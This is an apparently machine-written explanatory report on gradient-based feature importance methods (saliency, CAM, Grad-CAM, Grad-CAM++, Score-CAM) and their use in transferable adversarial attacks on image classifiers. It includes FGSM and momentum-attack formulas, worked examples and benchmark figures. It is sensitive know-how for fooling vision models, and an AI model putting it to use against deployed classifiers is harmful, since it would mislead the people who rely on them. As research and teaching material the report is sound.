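# Gradient-based feature importance in convolutional networks and its use in adversarial attacks

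## What does it mean to attack the features of a convolutional network?

Gradient-based feature importance methods score the internal values of an image classifier by how strongly each one supports a given class. Since about 2020, researchers have used these scores to build adversarial attacks, which alter a picture so slightly that a person hardly notices, but cause a classifier to mislabel it. The attacker uses the scores to choose which internal values to suppress and which to strengthen. The usual aim is an image that also fools classifiers the attacker cannot access.

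### From pixels to logits

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A computer stores a colour photograph of a goose, 299 pixels wide and 299 high, as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window of learned weights, called a filter, across these grids. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the window by the filter's weights and adds the products to produce one entry in a new grid. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives large sums where a bright area meets a dark one to its right, and sums near zero on plain sky.

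The new grid is a feature map, and each number in it is a feature (some papers call it a neuron). A layer with 256 filters produces 256 feature maps, which are the input channels of the next layer. Two simpler operations come between convolutions. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing each small block, often 2 × 2, with its largest value or its average. Each feature depends on a neighbourhood of the previous layer, so a feature deep in the network depends on a wide area of the photograph. Early features respond to edges and colours, while later ones respond to something more like a beak or a patch of plumage.

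At the end, the network combines its last features into one raw score per class, called a logit. Classifiers for ImageNet, the photograph collection used in nearly all of this research, have 1,000 logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. If "goose" has a logit of 5, "swan" has a logit of 3, and the other classes are negligible, the probability of goose is about 0.88. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability, here about 0.13. If the probability of goose fell to 0.1, the loss would rise to 2.3.

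A gradient describes how an output such as the loss responds to small changes. If a small increase in one pixel value raises the loss by 0.002 per unit, the gradient's entry for that pixel value is 0.002. A negative entry means that raising the pixel value lowers the loss. Backpropagation, which is also used to train these networks, computes the entries for all 268,203 pixel values of the goose photograph in one backward pass. The same calculation can stop at a middle layer and give the derivative of a logit with respect to every feature there. A gradient is only a local description because ReLU and pooling put bends in the function the network computes. An entry that is accurate for a change of one unit can be badly wrong for a change of sixteen.

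### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model misclassify it. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who searched for the smallest change that would produce an error and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Other networks often misclassified the altered images too, even when they had been trained on different data. In a test on handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3 percent of the images built against a network with two layers of 200 units. Random noise about one and a half times as strong caused no errors in the smaller network, and noise more than four times as strong caused errors only 5 percent of the time.

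Most later attacks work within a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. This limit is written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute difference at any pixel value. The common budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale goes back at least to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). They tried budgets from 2 to 128 and then kept to 16 or less, because changes of that size look like faint noise if they are visible at all.

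In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to show why such small changes can fool a network. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, always in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the sum by ε × m × n. Larger images have more inputs, so the same ε moves the sum further. In the goose photograph, shifting every pixel value by one grey level moves the sum by 268 if the weights have an average size of 0.001.

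### FGSM and its momentum form

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this reasoning into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here y is the true class, J is the cross-entropy loss, and ∇J is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

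One long step relies on the gradient staying roughly constant over the whole distance. The iterative form, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the basic iterative method (BIM), takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))}, starting from x₀ = x

The subscript t counts the steps and α is the step size. Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the range of 0 to 255. α is usually set to ε/T, where T is the total number of steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that the image then stays within ε of the original at every step, even without clipping. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a closely related attack, starts from a randomly perturbed image and does need clipping.

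The version that most feature-level attacks use is MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, which many papers call MIM. It comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Its steps follow a running total of gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁, starting from g₀ = 0

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)}

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Dividing by that sum puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale, since their raw sizes vary widely. The decay factor μ sets how much weight the gradients from earlier steps keep. At μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the scaled gradients so far. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that the adversarial images fooled other networks most often when μ was about 1.

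### Source models, target models and overfitting

All three formulas need the gradient, and so they need full access to the network. Researchers call an attack with such access a white-box attack. Without it, an attacker can send the network many queries and work from the answers, or can use a transfer attack, which needs no queries at all. In a transfer attack the attacker computes the altered image on a network of their own, the source model or surrogate, and then tries it on a different network, the target model or victim. Transferability is how often this works. (A "targeted" attack is something else: one in which the attacker picks the wrong class in advance. Most of the attacks in this report are non-targeted, and any wrong class counts as a success.)

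Dong and colleagues made images on Inception-v3 and measured the percentage that each of four networks misclassified:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

In the 2017 figures, I-FGSM fooled the source model every time but did worse than the one-step attack, FGSM, on every other model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with ResNet-50 as the source and found the same pattern. I-FGSM fooled the source 99.6 percent of the time but had a lower success rate than FGSM on all twelve of the other models and defences.

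This is usually called overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. Dong and colleagues describe the attacker as "training" an image on the source model, and they treat transferability as the counterpart of generalisation. Their best evidence is that as the number of steps grows from one to ten, I-FGSM gradually becomes less successful against other networks, while MI-FGSM maintains its success rate. They explain this by the fact that networks for the same task learn similar but not identical boundaries between classes. Greedily increasing the loss can leave the image at a local maximum that exists only in the source model, and momentum helps to move the image past it.

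Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, propose an explanation based on features. During training, a classifier exploits any signal that improves its accuracy, including faint patterns unrelated to what people recognize as a goose, and each network learns its own set of these patterns. The loss at the output layer depends on them as well as on the features of the bird, so much of the perturbation from an attack on that loss can go toward changing patterns that other networks do not use. This explanation is plausible, but the gap between source and target success shows only that overfitting happens, not which features are responsible.

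### Why attack a middle layer?

A feature-level attack keeps the update rule but replaces the loss J with a function of the feature maps at a chosen layer, called the attacked layer. The simplest such function is the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the original, which the attacker tries to maximize.

One reason to attack intermediate layers is that a faint disturbance in the image can become a large one in a feature map. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) observe, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, that the perturbation budget ties the size of a change to its visibility only in the pixels, not inside the network. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that, empirically, larger disturbances in middle layers generally go with higher transferability.

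The other reason concerns what the layers contain. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, suggest that early layers build features that suit the task and the data, and that the last layers process these further in ways specific to one network. A middle layer would then contain developed features of a class, such as goose, that are not yet tailored to that network's output. In a test where the attacker chose the target class, they made images on DenseNet-121 and tried them on ResNet-50. The momentum attack on the output layer caused an error in 45.5 percent of cases and produced the chosen class in 2.2 percent. One of their attacks on a middle layer reached 81.7 and 30.9 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the middle layer, because their method also trains a small extra classifier for every class it attacks, using the whole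 ImageNet training set.

Attacking a middle layer does not by itself prevent overfitting to the source model. Attacks that simply increase the distance between feature maps distort everything in the layer, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that they still tend to overfit. In tests by Wang, Guo and colleagues, one such attack had a higher success rate than MI-FGSM when the images were transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 (60.3 versus 41.6 percent), but a lower one from VGG-16 to Inception-v3 (73.6 versus 80.3 percent). The layer contains both features of the object in the image and accidental patterns, and importance weights are an attempt to tell them apart.

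### The usual test

Papers in this field report results against both normally trained and adversarially trained models. In adversarial training, developers mix adversarial images, with their correct labels, into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on handwritten digits in 2014 and cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the network tends to overfit to the attack used in training, and that it often learns to make its gradients useless to an attacker without moving the boundaries between classes very far. Ensemble adversarial training largely overcomes the gradient problem by also using adversarial images made on several other networks. Such models were hard to fool in 2017, when MI-FGSM images made on a single network succeeded less than 16 percent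 of the time against the most robust one that Dong and colleagues tested. But in the competition, a model of this type classified 77 percent of adversarial images correctly on average and under 2 percent against the attack that worked best against it.

That competition, which Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, also supplied the images. The organisers wanted images that no public dataset had used, so they collected new ones that fit ImageNet's classes, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. The 1,000 images that they gave participants for development became known in later papers as the "ImageNet-compatible dataset".

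The set-up of Wang, Guo and colleagues is typical. They use the 1,000 images, a budget of 16, ten steps of 1.6 each, and MI-FGSM with a decay factor of 1. Their seven normally trained models are Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and VGG-19, four of which are used in turn as the source model. Their five adversarially trained models are all versions of Inception-v3 or Inception-ResNet-v2. They measure the success rate, which is the share of adversarial images that a given model misclassifies. The 2026 benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues uses the same images, budget and number of steps, but its targets include defences that clean the image before classifying it and four vision transformers, a newer kind of classifier that does not rely mainly on convolution.

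*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge adversarial images, avoids this image set partly because some of the pictures carry watermarks or already look edited. It also objects that if a target model mislabels the original picture, the attack is credited with a success it didn't cause. Dong and colleagues had guarded against this in 2017 by testing on 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all their models classified correctly. The problem probably affects the 2026 figures. Against one adversarially trained model, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score 40.0, 39.7 and 40.6 percent. Their scores differ so much elsewhere that they would be unlikely to be this close unless the model already misclassified most of the images counted as successes before they were altered.

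## How do gradients and class activations score a feature?

Most of the importance weights in feature-level attacks come from methods that researchers built to explain classifiers by finding which parts of an image led to the network's answer. Each method below works on a single image, and all except Score-CAM need only one backward pass. They differ in whether they score pixels, channels or single features, and in whether the score can be negative.

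### A two-channel example

We can compare the methods on a tiny made-up network whose last convolutional layer has two channels, each with a 2 × 2 feature map. For one photograph, channel 1 is (4, 0 / 0, 0) and channel 2 is (1, 1 / 1, 1), where the slash separates the top and bottom rows. Channel 1 might respond to a goose's beak in the top left corner. Channel 2 might respond weakly to white plumage all over the picture, which counts against "goose" in this network because it suggests a swan.

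The network reduces each feature map to its average, an operation known as global average pooling. Both averages are 1. The logit for "goose" is 3 times the first average minus 2 times the second:

S = 3 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 1

Channel 1 therefore adds 3 to the logit and channel 2 subtracts 2. An attacker who wants to lower S can weaken the response to the beak, strengthen the response to white plumage, or both.

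### Pixel saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored the pixels themselves. They started from a linear classifier, S = w · x + b, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel value matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

One backward pass gives w. The saliency of the pixel in row i and column j is the largest absolute value among its three colour channels c:

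M(i, j) = maximum over c of |w(i, j, c)|

If a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.002, −0.005 and 0.001, its saliency is 0.005, the largest absolute value. The saliency map records this score at the pixel's position, without the derivative's sign or colour channel. FGSM takes a closely related gradient but uses only the sign of each entry, not its size.

Simonyan and colleagues interpret the most salient pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and they expected these pixels to lie on the object. The interpretation follows from the definition of a derivative, but their expectation about location is a guess that needs testing. They used the most salient 5 percent of pixels to sample the object's colours and the least salient 30 percent to sample the background's. They then cut out the object by colour and drew a box around it. In a 2013 ImageNet competition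 for locating objects, their method had an error rate of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, whose training data also included hand-drawn boxes.

They differentiated the logit, not the softmax probability. While generating artificial images to maximise a class, they had noticed that the probability of the class can rise simply because the logits of other classes fall. Most later methods also use the logit, but Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that a feature that raises every logit equally has no effect on the probabilities. If channel 1 also had a weight of 3 for every other class, the beak would add 3 to the goose logit without making "goose" any more likely. To correct for this, they subtract from each weight its average over all classes.

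### The gradient at a feature map

At a convolutional layer, the backward pass computes ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), the derivative of the logit with respect to the feature at row i and column j of channel k. In the example, each channel averages four features, so the gradient is 3/4 = 0.75 for every feature in channel 1 and −2/4 = −0.5 for every feature in channel 2.

This raw gradient keeps the sign, channel and position, but it does not depend directly on how active the feature is. The three zero activations in channel 1 have the same gradient as the activation of 4, although they contribute nothing to the logit.

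Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a measure of the present contribution:

rₖ(i, j) = Aₖ(i, j) × ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The result is (3, 0 / 0, 0) for channel 1 and (−0.5, −0.5 / −0.5, −0.5) for channel 2. The channels sum to 3 and −2, which add up to the logit of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues describe this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact here because the logit is linear in the features. Replacing the 4 with 0 lowers S by 3, from 1 to −2. Shrikumar and colleagues also show that in networks built from ReLUs and other piecewise-linear operations, the product matches layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the output score backward one layer at a time.

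Heatmaps of these scores often show their signs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes heatmaps in which red marks features that raise the output and blue marks features that suppress it.

Gradient times activation is zero whenever either factor is zero, which can hide a real effect. Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0, and 0.1 when both are −1. At −1 a ReLU is switched off, so both gradients are zero and both inputs score zero despite the drop in output. Integrated gradients, covered in a later section, use gradients from a series of images instead. The zeros also matter to an attacker who wants to add features. If one of the four values in channel 2 were 0, its product would be 0, but the raw gradient would still show that raising the value by one unit lowers S by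 0.5.

### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) uses the network's own weights in place of a gradient. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed it for networks that end, like the one in the example, with global average pooling and a single layer of weights. The logit of such a network is a weighted sum of averages:

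S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Here wₖ is the weight of channel k and Z is the number of positions in a feature map. Changing the order of the sums turns the logit into an average over positions:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

M is the class activation map. In the example it is 3 times channel 1 minus 2 times channel 2, or (10, −2 / −2, −2), and its average is 1. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of an average, so the weights would be 0.75 and −0.5, and the map would be (2.5, −0.5 / −0.5, −0.5), which sums to 1. They enlarge the map to the size of the photograph to display it.

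CAM keeps the position and sign of each total, but not how much each channel contributed. The 10 in the top left corner is the sum of 12 from the beak channel and −2 from the plumage channel, and the map shows only the 10.

The method also restricts the choice of network. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, add a convolutional layer with pooling, and retrain. This raised the classification error of VGG from 31.2 to 33.4 percent, and that of AlexNet from 42.6 to 51.1 percent. But the maps located objects better than pixel saliency did. The top-5 localisation error, which allows five guesses per image, was 45.1 percent for the modified VGG, against 51.5 percent for pixel saliency on the original.

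### Grad-CAM and its final ReLU

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network by replacing the weight wₖ with an average of gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer of any network that allows backpropagation. In the example, α₁ is 0.75 and α₂ is −0.5. The weighted sum is (2.5, −0.5 / −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU turns it into (2.5, 0 / 0, 0). Each αₖ is the CAM weight divided by 4, so before the ReLU the map is CAM's map divided by 4. Stretching the map to a fixed range for display removes this difference in scale. On an unmodified VGG-16, Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM did on the rebuilt version, with a top-1 error of 56.5 percent against CAM's 57.2 percent and a top-5 error of 46.4 percent against CAM's 45.1 percent.

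Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what supports the class, and because negative areas probably belong to other classes in the picture. In a separate test on single crops of each image, removing the ReLU raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.7 to 75.0 percent. Another variant, which discarded the sign of every gradient by taking its absolute value, had an error of 58.2 percent, slightly lower than the original. They caution that most ImageNet pictures show only one class, so the test barely measures whether a map can distinguish between classes. The test also doesn't measure whether negative scores are correct, only how well the map locates the object.

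An attacker also needs to know which features lower the score. Suppose an attack could change each feature in the example by at most 0.5. Lowering the 4 to 3.5 would reduce S from 1 to 0.625, while raising the four features of channel 2 from 1 to 1.5 would reduce it to 0. The Grad-CAM map of (2.5, 0 / 0, 0) doesn't show this negative evidence. The weights αₖ keep their signs because the ReLU is applied after them, so an attacker can identify which channels to strengthen from the weights but not from the finished map alone.

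Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a "counterfactual" map, made by reversing the sign of the gradients and then following the same steps. It highlights areas whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. In the example it is (0, 0.5 / 0.5, 0.5). This map misses the top left corner, where white plumage also counts against "goose" but the beak outweighs it. The two maps together show 2.5 in favour and 1.5 against, while gradient times activation gives 3 in favour and 2 against, because summing over channels before separating the signs cancels part of the evidence on both sides.

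Some recent work on explanations has returned to negative evidence. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) presents BiCAM, a method for vision transformers that keeps both positive and negative evidence. Its evaluation removes the 196 patches of an image one at a time, once starting from the most important and once from the least important, and measures how differently the two orders affect the prediction. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382 and the next best method 0.369. The gains were modest throughout, but somewhat larger on images containing two classes, where negative evidence ought to matter most. BiCAM scored 0.463 against 0.427 on one such dataset and 0.441 against 0.414 on another.

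In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the two animals, which the researchers present as a strength of the method. The result also suggests that an attack can change the output while leaving much of the internal evidence for the original classes in place, although a single photograph is weak support for that.

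### What one weight per channel loses

A Grad-CAM weight contains no information about position. If the 4 in channel 1 moved to the bottom right corner, the average, the logit and both weights would stay the same. Multiplying the weight by the feature map shows where the channel is active, but not how much the activity at each position affects the logit.

In the example this makes no difference, because global average pooling gives every feature in a channel the same gradient. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) examines networks without this pooling. Suppose the last layer of the example has a separate weight for every feature, and the weights for channel 2 are (1, −1 / −1, −1). Their average is still −0.5 and the logit is still 1, so Grad-CAM produces the same weights and the same map. But white plumage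 in the top left corner now supports "goose". An attacker who relies on the channel weight and raises all four features by 0.5 lowers S by 1, whereas raising only the other three would lower it by 1.5.

HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each feature by its own gradient and only then sums over the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient and adds up the products at each position. For the altered example it gives (4, −1 / −1, −1), which sums to the logit. Draelos and Carin prove that when a network ends in a single fully connected layer (one with a separate weight for every feature), the HiResCAM map at the last convolutional layer reflects exactly what goes into the logit. On two such networks, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from about 0.6 to 3.0, depending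 on the class. The distance for HiResCAM was always 0, but this follows from the proof and is not an independent measurement.

Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of objects slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8 against 29.1 percent on one network and 29.4 against 28.9 percent on the other. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap is the wrong test for an explanation. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map should highlight the tracks. Averaging the gradients tends to spread the highlighted area, and on these pictures the extra area happened to cover more of the object.

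For a more direct test, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, 2024) trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most CAM-type methods still gave positive scores to areas in that part.

The proof about HiResCAM covers only the last convolutional layer, while feature-level attacks usually target a middle one. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in global average pooling, so at their last convolutional layer CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all highlight the same areas. In earlier layers, the gradients within a channel generally differ between positions, so averaging them discards information. No method in this family comes with a guarantee there.

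### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) examines a different effect of averaging. In its illustration, three feature maps with 80 positions each respond to parts of the same object. The first is active at 15 positions, the second at 4 and the third at 2. If the gradient is 1 wherever a map is active and 0 elsewhere, the Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part nearly vanishes from the final map. The same happens to small objects when a picture contains several objects of one class.

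Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of positive gradients:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ aₖ(i, j) × ReLU(∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j)), where Y = exp(S)

To find the coefficients aₖ(i, j), Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the class score is a weighted sum of the feature maps, and then differentiate that equation twice. This would normally require second and third derivatives of the score. With an exponential output and a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the higher derivatives become powers of the ordinary gradient g = ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), so one backward pass is enough:

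aₖ(i, j) = g² / (2g² + g³ × ΣAₖ)

ΣAₖ is the sum of all activations in the channel. For channel 1 in the example, g is 0.75 and ΣAₖ is 4, so the coefficient is 0.5625 / (1.125 + 1.6875) = 0.2. Summing over the four positions gives a weight of 4 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.6, multiplied by *e* because Y is exp(1). For channel 2, the denominator is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the coefficient is undefined, but the ReLU sets the negative gradients to zero anyway. Apart from the factor *e*, the map is (2.4, 0 / 0, 0).

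Grad-CAM++ therefore discards negative evidence earlier than Grad-CAM does. In Grad-CAM, channel 2 had a weight of −0.5, which lowered the top left value from 3 to 2.5. In Grad-CAM++ its weight is zero, so an attacker cannot tell what to strengthen even from the channel weights.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this choice with a test called average drop. They multiply the image by the map, run the result through the network, and record the percentage by which its confidence in the class falls. If the confidence goes from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50 percent. A low average means that the map has preserved the information the network uses to recognize the class. With VGG-16 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, the average drop was 19.5 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 28.5 percent for Grad-CAM. When they included negative gradients in the Grad-CAM++ weights, the drop rose to 32.4 percent. This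 supports using only positive gradients to decide which parts of a picture to keep. It provides little evidence about whether negative scores can guide what an attack should add, because the test never strengthens a feature.

The advantage of Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM also depends on the network. On ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured a much smaller average drop for Grad-CAM++ with VGG-16 (36.8 percent, against 46.6 for Grad-CAM), but only a slightly smaller one with ResNet-50 (28.9 against 30.4). Grad-CAM had the smaller drop in two recent studies of small, specialised networks. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports 97.4 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 53.7 percent for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the network used the whole hand. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies diseased leaves,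 reports 61.6 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 41.5 percent for Grad-CAM. *CASE* (2025) compared several methods with a new one by measuring how far confidence fell after the most highlighted pixels were removed. On VGG, Grad-CAM++ did significantly better than the new method and Grad-CAM did not. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, neither differed significantly from the new method. The original Grad-CAM++ experiments mainly used VGG-16, which seems to have favoured Grad-CAM++.

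Using only positive gradients can also weaken the link between a map and the class it should explain. LayerCAM multiplies every feature by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero. In *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), LayerCAM was the best of the existing methods at pointing to the object, but its maps changed little when random weights replaced the classifier's own. Grad-CAM++ maps changed more than LayerCAM's, but less than those of most other gradient-based methods. This is probably because activations after a ReLU are never negative. If the weights applied to them cannot be negative either, nothing is subtracted, and the map is bright wherever the layer is active, whatever the class.

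### Score-CAM: weights without gradients

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that a gradient describes only a small change, while a channel's importance should reflect how its part of the image affects the score. In one example, they compared three channels by giving the network only the area each one highlighted, and the channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes a similar argument about gradient and activation maps, noting that a feature can be active and the score can be sensitive to it even if the feature isn't enough to sustain the prediction.

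Score-CAM measures the effect directly. For each channel, it enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the image by this mask and runs the result through the network:

Cₖ = f(X ∘ Hₖ) − f(X_b)

X is the image, Hₖ is the mask, ∘ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, f is the class score, and X_b is a baseline image. The published algorithm computes the weights by applying a softmax to the values Cₖ over the channels. It then combines the feature maps and applies a ReLU, as Grad-CAM does.

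The example has no input image, so we cannot compute the values Cₖ from it. Channel 2 also has the same value everywhere, so rescaling it would mean dividing zero by zero. But suppose the two masked images gave scores of 3 and −2. The softmax would turn these into weights of about 0.993 and 0.007. A channel that counts against the class therefore gets a small positive weight, and its sign is lost before the final ReLU.

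Wang and colleagues kept half the pixels of each of 2,000 ImageNet images and measured how far VGG-16's class score dropped. The average drop was 31.5 percent for Score-CAM, 45.5 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8 percent for Grad-CAM. The test favors Score-CAM, which sets its weights by masking the image and checking the class score, much as the test does. Score-CAM requires one forward pass per channel, or 512 passes at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, while Grad-CAM requires one forward and one partial backward pass.

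### Scores per pixel, per channel and per feature

Papers on attacks use the word "importance" for scores given to pixels, channels or individual features, and the number of scores differs greatly between them. For example, the third block of VGG-16 turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 feature maps of 56 × 56. Scoring every pixel gives 50,176 scores, scoring every channel gives 256, and scoring every feature gives 802,816. CAM and Grad-CAM maps have one score for each of the 3,136 positions in a feature map, and enlarging them to the size of the photograph gives a score per pixel.

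| Score | One number for each | Value in the example | Can be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel saliency | pixel | none, as the example has no pixels | no |
| Raw gradient | feature | 0.75 in channel 1, −0.5 in channel 2 | yes |
| Gradient times activation | feature | (3, 0 / 0, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5 / −0.5, −0.5) | yes |
| CAM map | position | (10, −2 / −2, −2) | yes |
| Grad-CAM weight | channel | 0.75 and −0.5 | yes |
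| Grad-CAM map | position | (2.5, 0 / 0, 0) | no |
| Grad-CAM++ weight | channel | 0.6 × *e* and 0 | no |
| Score-CAM weight | channel | depends on the image | no |

Scores per feature can be reduced to the coarser kinds. Averaging the raw gradients over positions gives the Grad-CAM weights, and summing gradient times activation over channels gives the HiResCAM map. The feature scores can't be recovered from these results, since many different sets of scores have the same average or sum. Attacks can use scores per pixel to direct the perturbation to certain areas of the picture, scores per channel to raise or lower a whole feature map, and scores per feature to raise or lower a map at a single position.

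## Why are raw gradient scores unreliable?

The raw gradient describes the network at one exact image, and an almost identical image can produce quite different scores. Heatmaps of raw gradients also tend to look grainy, with high scores scattered over the background as well as the object.

### Why the gradient jumps

Each ReLU is either on or off, and it outputs zero when it is off. As long as no ReLU switches, a network built from ReLUs and convolutions is a linear function of the image, and its gradient stays constant. When a change in the image switches a ReLU, the network becomes a different linear function and its gradient jumps.

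Suppose that the goose logit depends on two pixel values, one in the beak and one in the grass. The beak pixel adds 0.5 to the logit for every grey level. The grass pixel, g, adds

2 · ReLU(g − 100) − 4 · ReLU(g − 101) + 4 · ReLU(g − 102) − 4 · ReLU(g − 103) + …

This sum rises by 2 as g goes from 100 to 101, falls by 2 from 101 to 102, and keeps zigzagging. Changing the beak pixel by 16 levels moves the logit by 8, while changing the grass pixel never moves it by more than 2. But at g = 100.5, the gradient is 2 for the grass and 0.5 for the beak. At g = 101.5, the gradient for the grass is −2, so a change of one level, too small to see, reverses its sign.

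In a deep network, the gradient at a feature is a sum over all the paths from that feature to the output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is on. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues used this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) to calculate how similar the gradients for two inputs should be. They assumed that each input turns on half the ReLUs in a layer and that a quarter are on for both. Half of the ReLUs that are on for one input are therefore on for the other, so a path through L layers that contributes for one input has a (1/2)ᴸ chance of contributing for the other. In a plain network with random weights, the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.03 after five layers and 0.001 after ten. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, slow the decline to roughly 1/√L in a ResNet with batch normalisation (a step that rescales the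 values in each layer).

L is the number of layers between the feature and the output, so a gradient at a middle layer should be steadier than one at the pixels. The calculation applies only to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training. The calculation also concerns pairs of different inputs, whereas slightly altered copies of one image share more active ReLUs.

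Gradients can fluctuate sharply even in trained networks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added a little noise to a photograph in small steps and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives for red, green and blue swung widely, although the first and last images looked the same to a person and the network classified every image along the way correctly. *SmoothGrad* also reports that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, so a heatmap can come out almost entirely black unless the values are capped at about the 99th percentile.

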